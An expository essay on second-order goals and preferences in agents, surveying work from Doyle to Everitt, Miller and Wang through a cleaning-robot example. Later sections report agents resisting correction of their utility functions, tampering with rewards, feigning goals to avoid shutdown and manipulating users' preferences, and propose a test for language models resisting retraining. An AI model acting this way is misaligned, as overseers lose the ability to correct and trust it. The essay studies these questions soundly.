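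In step 1, the second-order goal listed(clean_kitchen) has to be a maintenance goal with a time limit, so that the kitchen goal stays listed until the owner has read the list. An achievement goal would disappear as soon as the robot adopted the kitchen goal. The robot might then drop the kitchen goal at three o'clock to save its battery and fail the inspection at six.

If the inspection is cancelled while the robot is still on the stairs, the subgoal no longer serves any purpose, so the robot simply drops it from the list and goes back to the windows. If the robot has already adopted the kitchen goal, the program needs to have recorded the right reason for it. Many planners record which goal each subgoal serves, and drop the subgoal when they drop that goal. But *having the goal* of a clean kitchen, rather than the clean kitchen itself, served the goal of staying in the house. The robot should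 therefore record that it performed adopt(clean_kitchen) in order to stay. After the cancellation, it can check whether it has any other reason to keep the goal.

This design only works if facts about goals and facts about floors can appear in the same formulas. *A Model for Deliberation, Action, and Introspection* (Doyle, 1980) describes an architecture with this property. A program built on it inspects itself and uses the resulting descriptions to make decisions. It represents and reasons about its own beliefs, desires, intentions, actions and skills in a single sort of language, so a desire can in principle be the object of another desire.

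Batali, in *Computational Introspection*, discusses Doyle's system and two others that manipulate representations of their own programs, one by Smith and one by Weyhrauch. Batali argues that an agent without introspection cannot represent some of the problems it has to solve. The inspection is one such problem for a robot whose language cannot refer to its goal list.

A program can describe itself as having goals without a readable goal base. Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015), in *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own*, built an agent that starts with no notion of its goals and learns them by observing itself. It senses each state of the world and each action it performs, and from these observations it learns the preconditions and effects of its actions, and a set of propositions that it appears to be trying to make true. It then explains an action by what the action achieved, which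 may be one of these goals or a precondition of a later action.

By this method, a robot that mops because of a fixed rule could conclude that it has the goal of a clean kitchen. Botelho and colleagues accept that such inferences may only be a way for the system to understand itself, since its behaviour may follow from rules that involve no goals. Second-order goals pose a further difficulty. If the window-cleaning robot gives the kitchen such a low priority that it never mops, it cannot tell from its own behaviour that a clean kitchen is on its list of goals.

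### What the designs cost

The table estimates the work for one decision. It assumes one rule for adopting and one for dropping each known goal, ten ordinary actions that are always possible, and a planner that tries every sequence of three actions.

| Design | What the program examines | With 10 known goals | With 20 known goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| fixed rules | the condition of every rule | 20 | 40 |
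| manager, if goals affect one another's value | every set of goals | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| manager, if each goal has its own separate value | every goal | 10 | 20 |
| planner without adopt and drop | every sequence of ordinary actions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| planner with adopt and drop | every sequence of actions | 8,000 | 27,000 |

Luck and d'Inverno's rule requires an agent to choose the best of all sets of known goals, so an exhaustive search would examine over a million sets for a repository of twenty goals. Scoring each goal separately takes much less computation, but it ignores conflicts between goals. If the robot has enough detergent for only one room, cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the garage may each be worth adopting as a goal, but adopting both may not be worthwhile.

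The planner has extra work because at every step the robot can either adopt or drop each of its known goals. With ten goals, this doubles the number of possible actions from ten to twenty. A planner that works backwards from the goal avoids most of this increase, because it searches only for actions that would help bring the goal about. When it plans for clean windows, it never considers adopting or dropping a goal, because neither cleans a window or makes it possible to clean one. It considers these actions only when the robot has a goal that depends on its goal list.

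The planner has a harder time predicting what the robot will do *after* it adopts a goal. The inspection does not require this, since the owner only reads the list. But suppose the robot adopted the kitchen goal so that it would later mop. To check this plan, the planner would have to work out what it would decide with the new list. If those later decisions also involved changing the list, it would have to simulate itself simulating itself. A designer can limit the depth of these simulations or use a rough forecast, such as "the robot usually pursues the first goal on its list".

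### Goal autonomy

Autonomy may seem to require that an agent have goals about its own goals. *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (Castelfranchi, 1995) distinguishes executive autonomy from motivational autonomy. *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (Castelfranchi, 2011) calls motivational autonomy "goal-autonomy" and explains it as an agent's having its own goals. A robot that chooses its own route to the kitchen but cleans whatever room its owner names has only executive autonomy.

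An autonomous agent can still take on other agents' goals. On Castelfranchi's definition, the robot adopts its owner's goal of a clean kitchen if it comes to have that goal because it believes she has it, and it keeps the goal only as long as she does. It may do so out of altruism, for its own benefit, or because the two are working toward a common goal. When it acts for its own benefit, a motive such as staying in the house gives it the goal that its owner get what she wants, which leads to the goal of a clean kitchen and then to the intention to mop.

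Every goal in this chain is first-order. To decide whether to adopt its owner's goal, the robot only has to check whether her having a clean kitchen would serve one of its own motives. Luck and d'Inverno's autonomous agents meet the same condition, since they adopt another agent's goals only when this is to their motivational advantage. Goal autonomy therefore does not require second-order goals.

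Second-order goals do not guarantee goal autonomy. A designer could give a robot the single goal of having whatever goals its owner wants it to have. This is a second-order goal, and the robot might plan cleverly to satisfy it, for example by asking her every morning what those goals are. Yet all its other goals would come from her, and it would have no motive for refusing any of them.

Castelfranchi's 1995 paper also describes a "double filter" architecture, which protects an agent from outside influence by giving it control over both its beliefs and its goals. The two kinds of control differ because promises and threats can change an agent's goals but not its beliefs. The owner can get the robot to adopt the kitchen goal by threatening to give the robot away, but the threat cannot make it believe that the kitchen is clean.

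These accounts locate autonomy in a particular part of the agent. *Autonomy* criticizes calling any agent autonomous if it behaves flexibly enough, because that definition leaves no way to identify the process that makes the agent autonomous. *Founding Autonomy* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2004) also ties autonomy to the agent's architecture, along with its skills, knowledge and external resources. On this view, an observer who sees all three robots adopt the kitchen goal must look at their programs to tell how autonomous they are.

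### Stopping the regress

If a goal about goals determines which goals the robot has, what determines whether the robot has *that* goal? Watson raised this problem for Frankfurt's second-order volitions, and designers have to solve it before an architecture can run.

Fixed rules are not goals, and the robot neither adopts nor evaluates them. Only the designer can explain why the robot has the rule about inspections.

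A manager could have a manager of its own, which would adjust how it scores goals, and so on. Luck and d'Inverno avoid this regress by putting motivations above the goals. Motivations are not goals, so the procedure that selects goals does not apply to them, and the agent cannot use that procedure to revise the motivations it depends on. They leave open how motivations change in response to the environment. Deliberation can lead to a similar regress if the manager has to deliberate about whether to deliberate. A fixed test that takes little computation ends it, such as interrupting everything when a child cries.

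When goals about goals are stored in the goal base, there is no top layer, because a goal of any order can go on the same list. The robot could therefore adopt clean_kitchen, listed(clean_kitchen), listed(listed(clean_kitchen)) and so on without end, so a planner that tried every possible adoption would never finish. A planner that works backwards from a goal does finish, because each adoption removes one "listed". To achieve listed(listed(clean_kitchen)), for example, the robot adopts listed(clean_kitchen). To achieve that goal, it adopts clean_kitchen, and then it mops. A goal with n "listed"s leads to n adoptions and then to ordinary work.

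This argument assumes that the conditions for adopting a goal do not mention further goals. Suppose a designer wanted the robot to adopt only goals that it wants to have, and so made adopt(g) require that listed(g) already be among the robot's goals. To adopt clean_kitchen, the robot would first need the goal listed(clean_kitchen). To adopt that goal, it would need the goal listed(listed(clean_kitchen)), and so on. A robot that started with no goals could never adopt any.

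The designer can keep the condition and still have a working robot by putting some goals into the goal base at the start. If listed(clean_kitchen) is one of them, the robot can adopt clean_kitchen with its own approval, although it never approved of listed(clean_kitchen) itself.

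## Preferences about preferences in agents that can change themselves

A goal divides futures into those that satisfy it and those that do not. A preference compares futures, and a utility function gives each one a number, so that an agent can weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely large one. A robot that prefers clean windows to a clean kitchen may also prefer having this preference to having the opposite one, which is a second-order preference. Second-order preferences matter most for an agent that can rewrite its own utility function, because it can act on them.

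### Jeffrey and Sen on ranking preferences

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in *Preference among Preferences* (1974), proposed a model of people like Frankfurt's unwilling addict. The addict prefers taking the drug to abstaining, but she would prefer to have the opposite preference. Jeffrey's decision theory can express this because it ranks propositions, and "she prefers taking the drug" is as much a proposition as "she takes the drug". An agent prefers the proposition with the higher desirability, which is an average over the situations w in which the proposition could be true:

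des(A) = Σ P(w | A) · des(w)

P(w | A) is the probability of w if A is true. Suppose the addict thinks three situations are possible.

| Situation | Desirability |
|---|---|
| she prefers taking the drug and takes it | 5 |
| she prefers taking the drug but abstains | 3 |
| she prefers abstaining and abstains | 8 |

An agent is deciding whether to take a drug. Taking it has a desirability of 5. Abstaining has a desirability of 8 if she prefers to abstain and 3 if she prefers the drug. Preferring to abstain has a desirability of 8, and preferring the drug has a desirability between 3 and 5, so she would rather have the preference for abstaining. But if she is 90 percent sure that she would still prefer the drug while abstaining, abstaining has an average desirability of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 8 = 3.5, so she prefers to take the drug. If she were less than 60 percent sure, abstaining would score more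 than 5, because it would be evidence that she prefers to abstain.

The example works only if she is unsure what she prefers. If she were certain that she preferred the drug, the proposition "she prefers abstaining" would have probability zero, and its desirability would be undefined. Nested goals had a similar problem when an agent's beliefs about its own goals were correct, and the solution here is similar too. She can be certain of what she prefers today and still rank the preferences she might have tomorrow.

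The example also depends on abstaining being worth more to her when she prefers it. Suppose she cared only about whether she took the drug, with taking it worth 5 and abstaining worth 3, and always acted on her preference. Preferring the drug would then be worth 5 and preferring to abstain 3, so she would prefer the preference she already has. Jeffrey's description fits her only if her preferences matter to her in themselves or affect something besides whether she takes the drug.

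Economic theory usually gives a person a single preference ordering. In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) objects that this ordering has to represent the person's interests, welfare, idea of what should be done and actual choices, and that a person who has no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool" (quoted in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006). He suggests ranking the preferences themselves to understand conflicts among them.

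A robot might act on the order windows, kitchen, garage, but consider the order kitchen, windows, garage to be right. A ranking of rankings can represent this by placing the order it considers right above the one it acts on. Three tasks have six possible orders, and there are 720 ways to rank those six without ties. Some of these rankings cannot be reduced to separate preferences about how to order each pair of tasks. The robot might favour putting the kitchen before the windows if the garage comes last, but the windows before the kitchen if the garage comes first, perhaps because it passes the windows on its way back from the garage. It then has no general preference about whether to prefer the kitchen to the windows.

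*Second-Order Preferences and Instrumental Rationality* (2011) argues that second-order preferences bear only on actions that change or maintain first-order preferences, and rejects the view that they override first-order ones. On this account, a cleaning robot with preferences about how it ranks rooms should consult those preferences when it decides whether to install an update that would change the ranking, but not when it decides which room to clean. This seems right for agents that can both act on their first-order preferences and change them, and it fits Watson's objection that a higher-order desire has no special authority over the desires it is about.

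### Revising a preference order

Sometimes an agent has to change its preferences and can only decide how. *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (Haret and Wallner, 2021) adapts to preferences a standard theory of belief revision, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson. The agent starts with a preference order and must accept a new preference, which may come from a user or from the agent's own moral commitments. It should give up no more of the old order than it has to.

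Suppose the robot's order is kitchen, windows, garage, and its owner insists that the garage come before the kitchen. Adding her preference to the old order would create a cycle, so the robot has to give up at least one of its direct comparisons, kitchen over windows or windows over garage. Following Sen's suggestion, Haret and Wallner use a ranking of these comparisons to choose what to give up.

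| Comparison that ranks higher | Revised order |
|---|---|
| kitchen over windows | garage, kitchen, windows |
| windows over garage | windows, garage, kitchen |
| neither | garage before kitchen, with the windows unranked |

In longer orders, some comparisons play no part in the conflict. If the old order also had the hall in last place, the method would work as follows:

1. Start with the owner's preference and add every comparison that does not conflict with it. All three other rooms stay ahead of the hall.
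2. Add the highest-ranking comparison that is part of the conflict, say kitchen over windows, unless it creates a cycle. It does not.
3. Try the next one, windows over garage. The garage is already ahead of the kitchen and the kitchen ahead of the windows, so this would create a cycle, and the robot leaves it out.

The revised order is garage, kitchen, windows, hall. The method needs much less information than a ranking of whole orders, since three rooms have only two direct comparisons. Haret and Wallner also prove a converse, that if an agent's revisions satisfy certain rationality conditions, a ranking of comparisons can explain them. Someone who watches the robot keep "kitchen over windows" and give up "windows over garage" can infer that the first comparison ranks higher.

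If comparisons tie, the resulting order can have gaps. The method starts from an order without gaps, so it is unclear whether the robot could use it again after the next request. The method also doesn't let the robot decide whether to accept the new preference, which an agent that can rewrite itself has to do.

### Three ways to value a new utility function

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) predicts that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification, because an agent is more likely to achieve a goal it keeps pursuing. In an example from *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a chess robot resists a change that would make it value checkers too, because it would then play less chess. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) describe a machine that aims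 to make paperclips and considers switching to thumbtacks. Its goal is still paperclips while it decides, so it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce and will probably keep the old one.

This argument assumes that the agent predicts how the change would affect its behaviour and judges the result by its current utility function. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines what happens when an agent calculates value in a way that violates one of these assumptions.

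In the model used by Everitt and colleagues, the agent chooses both an ordinary action, such as mopping, and its next utility function at each step. A utility function scores each step between 0 and 1, based on what the agent has done and observed so far. The agent adds up the expected scores, giving later steps less weight through a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Its policy is its rule for picking actions. The researchers compare three kinds of agent.

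| Agent | Utility function that scores future steps | Policy that the agent expects to follow after a change |
|---|---|---|
| hedonistic | the one it will have then | its present or its new policy (the result is the same) |
| ignorant | the one it has now | its present policy |
| realistic | the one it has now | its new policy |

A hedonistic agent does best by adopting a utility function that gives every situation a score of 1. With a discount factor of γ, its total is then 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible, which is 10 if γ is 0.9. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and can set its utility to 1, whatever happens, by entering a command instead of a move. After that, it has no reason to play well, though it may have a reason to stop anyone from undoing the change.

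An ignorant agent is indifferent between functions because it expects to behave the same way whichever one it chooses. It may therefore change itself by accident and perform very badly afterwards. Such an agent may know that it can modify itself, and have an accurate model of the world that includes its own program, but still calculate value in a way that leaves out the effect on its later choices.

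A realistic agent makes only harmless changes to itself. Suppose that, after some possible observation, a new function would lead it to act worse by the standard of its current one. Because the agent gives every possible observation some probability, this mistake lowers the expected value of the change, so the agent does better by keeping its current function. The same reasoning applies at every later step. The agent can still make changes that don't affect how well it acts, such as rewriting its program to run faster or adopting a function that would lead it to act badly only in situations it never reaches.

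Everitt and colleagues show that, for a realistic agent, every optimal policy is safe in the sense that it leaves the agent unmodified. Hibbard had earlier shown only that at least one optimal policy does this. That is also true of ignorant agents, which may or may not follow such a policy.

### A robot that can switch

Suppose the robot's utility function gives one point for each clean room, and it can switch to a function that gives one point for each polished tile. If it keeps its function, it cleans 10 rooms. If it switches, it cleans 4 rooms and polishes 50 tiles. For simplicity, the scores below are undiscounted totals with no limit on the score for each step.

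| Robot | Value of keeping | Value of switching | What it does | Rooms it cleans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hedonistic | 10 | 50 | switches | 4 |
| ignorant | 10 | 10 | either | 10 or 4 |
| realistic | 10 | 4 | keeps its function | 10 |

The ignorant robot assigns 10 to switching because it expects to keep cleaning rooms as before. If it switches, it cleans only 4 rooms.

The hedonistic robot's decision depends on the units of the new function. If each tile earned a tenth of a point, the new function would rank all outcomes the same way, but switching would be worth only 5 points and the robot would keep its old function. Points for rooms and points for tiles have no common unit unless a designer supplies one. The realistic robot does not need a common unit, because it compares 10 rooms with 4 rooms.

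When the preferences are a person's, it is less obvious that the current ones should decide. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study AI systems that can influence what their users want. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user named Bob. Bob initially scores this at −100, but once he believes the theories, he scores each further exposure at 100.

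If the system scores each step by the preferences Bob has at the time, as a hedonistic agent would, it turns him into a conspiracy theorist whenever it plans over more than two steps. If it scores every step by his initial preferences, as a realistic agent would, it leaves him alone. But if Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the second rule makes the system keep him one. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find that each either encourages undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious.

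A realistic agent likewise tries to preserve its own current utility function. Everitt and colleagues point out that if designers give it the wrong function, it will resist their attempts to correct it. If the function is supposed to change as the agent learns what people value, the agent will prefer to become one that no longer learns. It may also stop exploring its surroundings, since exploration usually means giving up some expected utility. The theorem therefore guarantees that the agent keeps its utility function in effect, which is desirable only if that function is a good one.

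The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which of its actions will change it, and how. It does not cover an agent that tampers with its inputs. A realistic chess program would not set its utility to a constant, but it might alter the chessboard program to receive a high reward without winning.

### Preferences that follow from utility and belief

In the model of Everitt and colleagues, a utility function can depend on what the agent does and observes, but not on which utility function it has. An agent of this kind can still prefer one function to another. If u is its current function, it can calculate the value of having a function f from the outcomes x that it expects:

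V(f) = Σ P(x | f) · u(x)

P(x | f) is the probability of outcome x if the agent has f. For the realistic robot above, V is 10 for the old function and 4 for the new one.

The window-cleaning robot needs a different calculation, because its owner will inspect it and give it away if it does not value a clean kitchen. Suppose its utility is the number of windows it cleans. If it leaves its utility function unchanged, it cleans 5 windows before its owner gives it away. If it adds the kitchen to its function, it stays and cleans 40 windows and sometimes the kitchen. V is therefore 5 for the old function and 40 for the new one. The robot prefers to value a clean kitchen, although its current function gives a clean kitchen no value.

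Here the robot can want to have a goal it does not already have, which was impossible when nested goals collapsed. All four combinations of wanting and wanting to want are possible. But u and P completely determine the robot's second-order preferences, so two realistic robots with the same utility function and the same beliefs must agree about which utility function they would rather have. If the owner cancels the inspection, P changes and the robot no longer has a reason to value the kitchen.

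The result is different if utility also depends on which function the agent has. The simplest way to represent this is to add a bonus, b(f), for having the function f:

V(f) = Σ P(x | f) · u(x) + b(f)

Suppose the robot that can clean 10 rooms or switch and clean 4 gives a bonus of 7 to having the new function. Switching is then worth 4 + 7 = 11, compared with 10 for not switching, so the robot switches even though it will clean six fewer rooms. Another robot with the same beliefs and the same value for rooms, but no bonus, would keep its function. Beliefs and utility from the outside world are therefore no longer enough to determine which function an agent wants to have.

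The bonus represents a *final* preference about one's own utility function, whereas the window-cleaning robot's preference is *instrumental*. One can tell them apart by making the outcomes the same for every function. Suppose a technician guarantees that exactly ten rooms will get clean, whatever function the robot has. An instrumental preference then disappears because P(x | f) is the same for every f, but a final preference remains because the bonus does not depend on the rooms.

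*A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing* (Ji, 2025) gives a model in which preferences matter apart from outcomes. An agent prefers "preferring x to y" to "preferring y to x" if she values willingly giving up y for x more than giving up x for y. A later version, *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and Choices* (Ji, 2026), applies the idea to an evaluator who judges choices by their outcomes and by what they reveal about the chooser's preferences. The later version begins with an anecdote about a wife upset about undone dishes. When her husband asks why she did not just tell him to do them, she answers that he should want to. Clean dishes alone would not satisfy her, but her preference is about someone else's preferences, so it is not second-order in the sense used here.

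A hedonistic agent also fits the second formula's pattern, since the value it gives to a future depends on which functions it will have along the way. One can describe it as having a single, permanent aim, to score highly by whatever function it has at the time. Miller and colleagues interpret a related case similarly. If a machine tampers with the internal meter that tracks its progress, they conclude that its designers were mistaken about its final goal, which was a high reading on the meter all along. On this interpretation, the hedonistic robot keeps its ultimate goal when it switches from rooms to tiles.

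A designer could discourage self-modification by using the bonus to penalise every change. Everitt and colleagues consider this unnecessary for realistic agents and point out that it would also discourage useful changes. It may be hard to write a penalty that exempts only changes that make the program faster without altering its behaviour.

### When a realistic agent would change its goals

Omohundro recognizes exceptions to his argument for goal preservation. Miller and colleagues list three from his paper, and the distinction between final and instrumental preferences helps sort them.

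| Situation | Reason for the change |
|---|---|
| the agent prefers its utility function to have a specific form | final |
| storing the utility function takes up substantial resources | instrumental |
| other agents will respond better to a different utility function | instrumental |

*Rational agents have universal drives* adds that an agent may accept a change to its goals if the alternative, such as being shut down, is even worse for its current goals. A very poor system might accept payment to modify its goals so that it promotes a marketer's products. A system that has lost a war might agree to a new utility function that preserves some of its original goals, since destruction would preserve none.

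Such bargains do not contradict the theorem about realistic agents, because Everitt and colleagues assume that an agent's modifications never affect what it observes. In their model, nobody can read the agent's utility function and respond to it, which rules out the window-cleaning robot's inspection, the marketer's offer and the terms of surrender. Realistic agents in these situations still calculate value in the same way, but keeping their current utility function is no longer the best choice according to that function.

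Miller and colleagues argue that this kind of exception could be common. They give three conditions that likely account for most cases: the agent expects to do better by its old function if it changes, it cares how others will treat it, and others can at least partly observe its function. In their main example, an AI system promises to reward a person named Alice if she is nice to it. Alice foresees that the system will have nothing to gain by rewarding her once she has been nice, so she is mean.

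Suppose the system gets 0 if Alice is mean, 10 if she is nice and gets no reward, and 7 if she is nice and gets a reward. If it keeps its utility function, it ends up with 0. Now suppose it visibly adds a penalty of 5 for breaking a promise to reward her. After Alice has been nice, breaking the promise is worth 10 − 5 = 5 and keeping it is worth 7, so the system will reward her. Alice can see this, so she is nice. By the old function, the change raises the system's score from 0 to 7.

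The system has thus acquired a final goal, keeping its promises, for an instrumental reason. Once it has this goal, it has the usual instrumental reason to preserve it. If it removed the penalty after Alice had been nice, it would go on to break its promise, an outcome its new function scores at only 5. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximizer that gives weight to human welfare so that its programmers will not turn it off. When it later becomes powerful enough to ignore them, it no longer wants to, and it searches its own code for any mechanism that might restore its old goals.

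A reputation for honesty could reduce the need for such changes, but Miller and colleagues argue that reputation works less well for agents that can modify themselves. An agent that broke a promise could win back trust by changing its utility function again, so it would have less to lose by cheating.

Miller and colleagues expect an agent to give up more or less of its original utility function depending on its environment. An agent with no serious rivals would keep its function, and one that faces a few powerful agents would make some changes. Where many comparable agents compete for survival, each would abandon almost all of its original function. Miller and colleagues present this as a challenge to the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Their examples count only against a strong version, which says this is true in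 every environment. They accept that for almost any combination of intelligence and goal, an agent can have both in some environment.

### Whether AI agents can change their objectives as people do

All the agents described so far judge a change by preferences they already have. People sometimes seem to change their aims when their existing preferences don't favour any option. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2026) discusses Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother. He preferred neither option, but he was not indifferent, because a slightly better chance of helping the war effort would not have settled the matter. On Wang's account, resolving such a choice means forming a preference by deliberating, not just selecting an option, as a coin flip would. The student would remake himself by forming that preference.

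Wang claims that no known technology lets current AI agents change their objectives as people change their desires. Wang relies on expert opinion to treat this as fact, since it is difficult to prove that something does not exist. Wang acknowledges that some systems modify their own reward functions to a limited extent, but argues that people designed the higher-level procedures for these changes to serve people's own purposes, whereas human self-change does not usually serve a higher authority.

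Wang denies only that agents which alter their own objectives do so with human autonomy. Theories of goal change in which an agent can plan to adopt a goal already describe such agents, and a program that could execute the chess program's command would alter its utility function. The origin of the procedure for changing objectives seems a weak reason to deny these agents human autonomy, because people did not choose the psychological mechanisms by which they deliberate either. A better criterion is whose purposes the procedure serves, but this concerns who has authority over the change, not whether the agent can make it.

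Wang also suggests that an agent could recognize hard choices by using several reward functions with slightly different weights and treating a choice as hard when they rank the options differently. Suppose one function ranks the kitchen higher and another ranks the garage higher. The robot could resolve the conflict by deleting one function, but a realistic evaluation would not tell it which, because each function ranks deleting the other above deleting itself. The robot's preferences about its preferences are therefore incomplete for the same reason as its preferences about rooms. To resolve the choice as Wang requires, it would need a reason that neither function supplies.

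Letting agents revise their own objectives might not be desirable. Wang notes that such agents could come to pursue goals that conflict with people's, and that their decisions could become harder to interpret. Perhaps people should always make some trade-offs between values themselves.

### Final and instrumental reasons in language models

It is unclear whether a language model has preferences in the sense these theories require. Wang argues that a model asked to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona plays the role of a decision-maker by predicting text, and does not have good weather or low prices as objectives of its own. Other researchers study models' choices as if they were decisions, and Wang reviews studies of topics such as risk aversion, loss aversion and moral dilemmas. These studies test first-order preferences, so they do not show whether a model would resist a change to its values.

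Resistance to retraining would not be enough to show a final preference. A model might argue against retraining because it predicts that the retrained version would harm users, which is an instrumental reason. An experimenter could adapt the robot test by describing the same retraining in two ways, one in which the retrained model will serve millions of people and one in which nobody will ever use it. If the model resists only in the first case, its reasons are probably instrumental. If it also resists in the second, the resistance may reflect a final preference.

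Other explanations would still be possible. The model may not believe that nobody will use it, it may reproduce how characters in its training text react to the prospect of change, or it may object to any modification at all. Comparing its reaction to a change in its values with its reaction to a trivial change, such as a new date format, would help test the last explanation.
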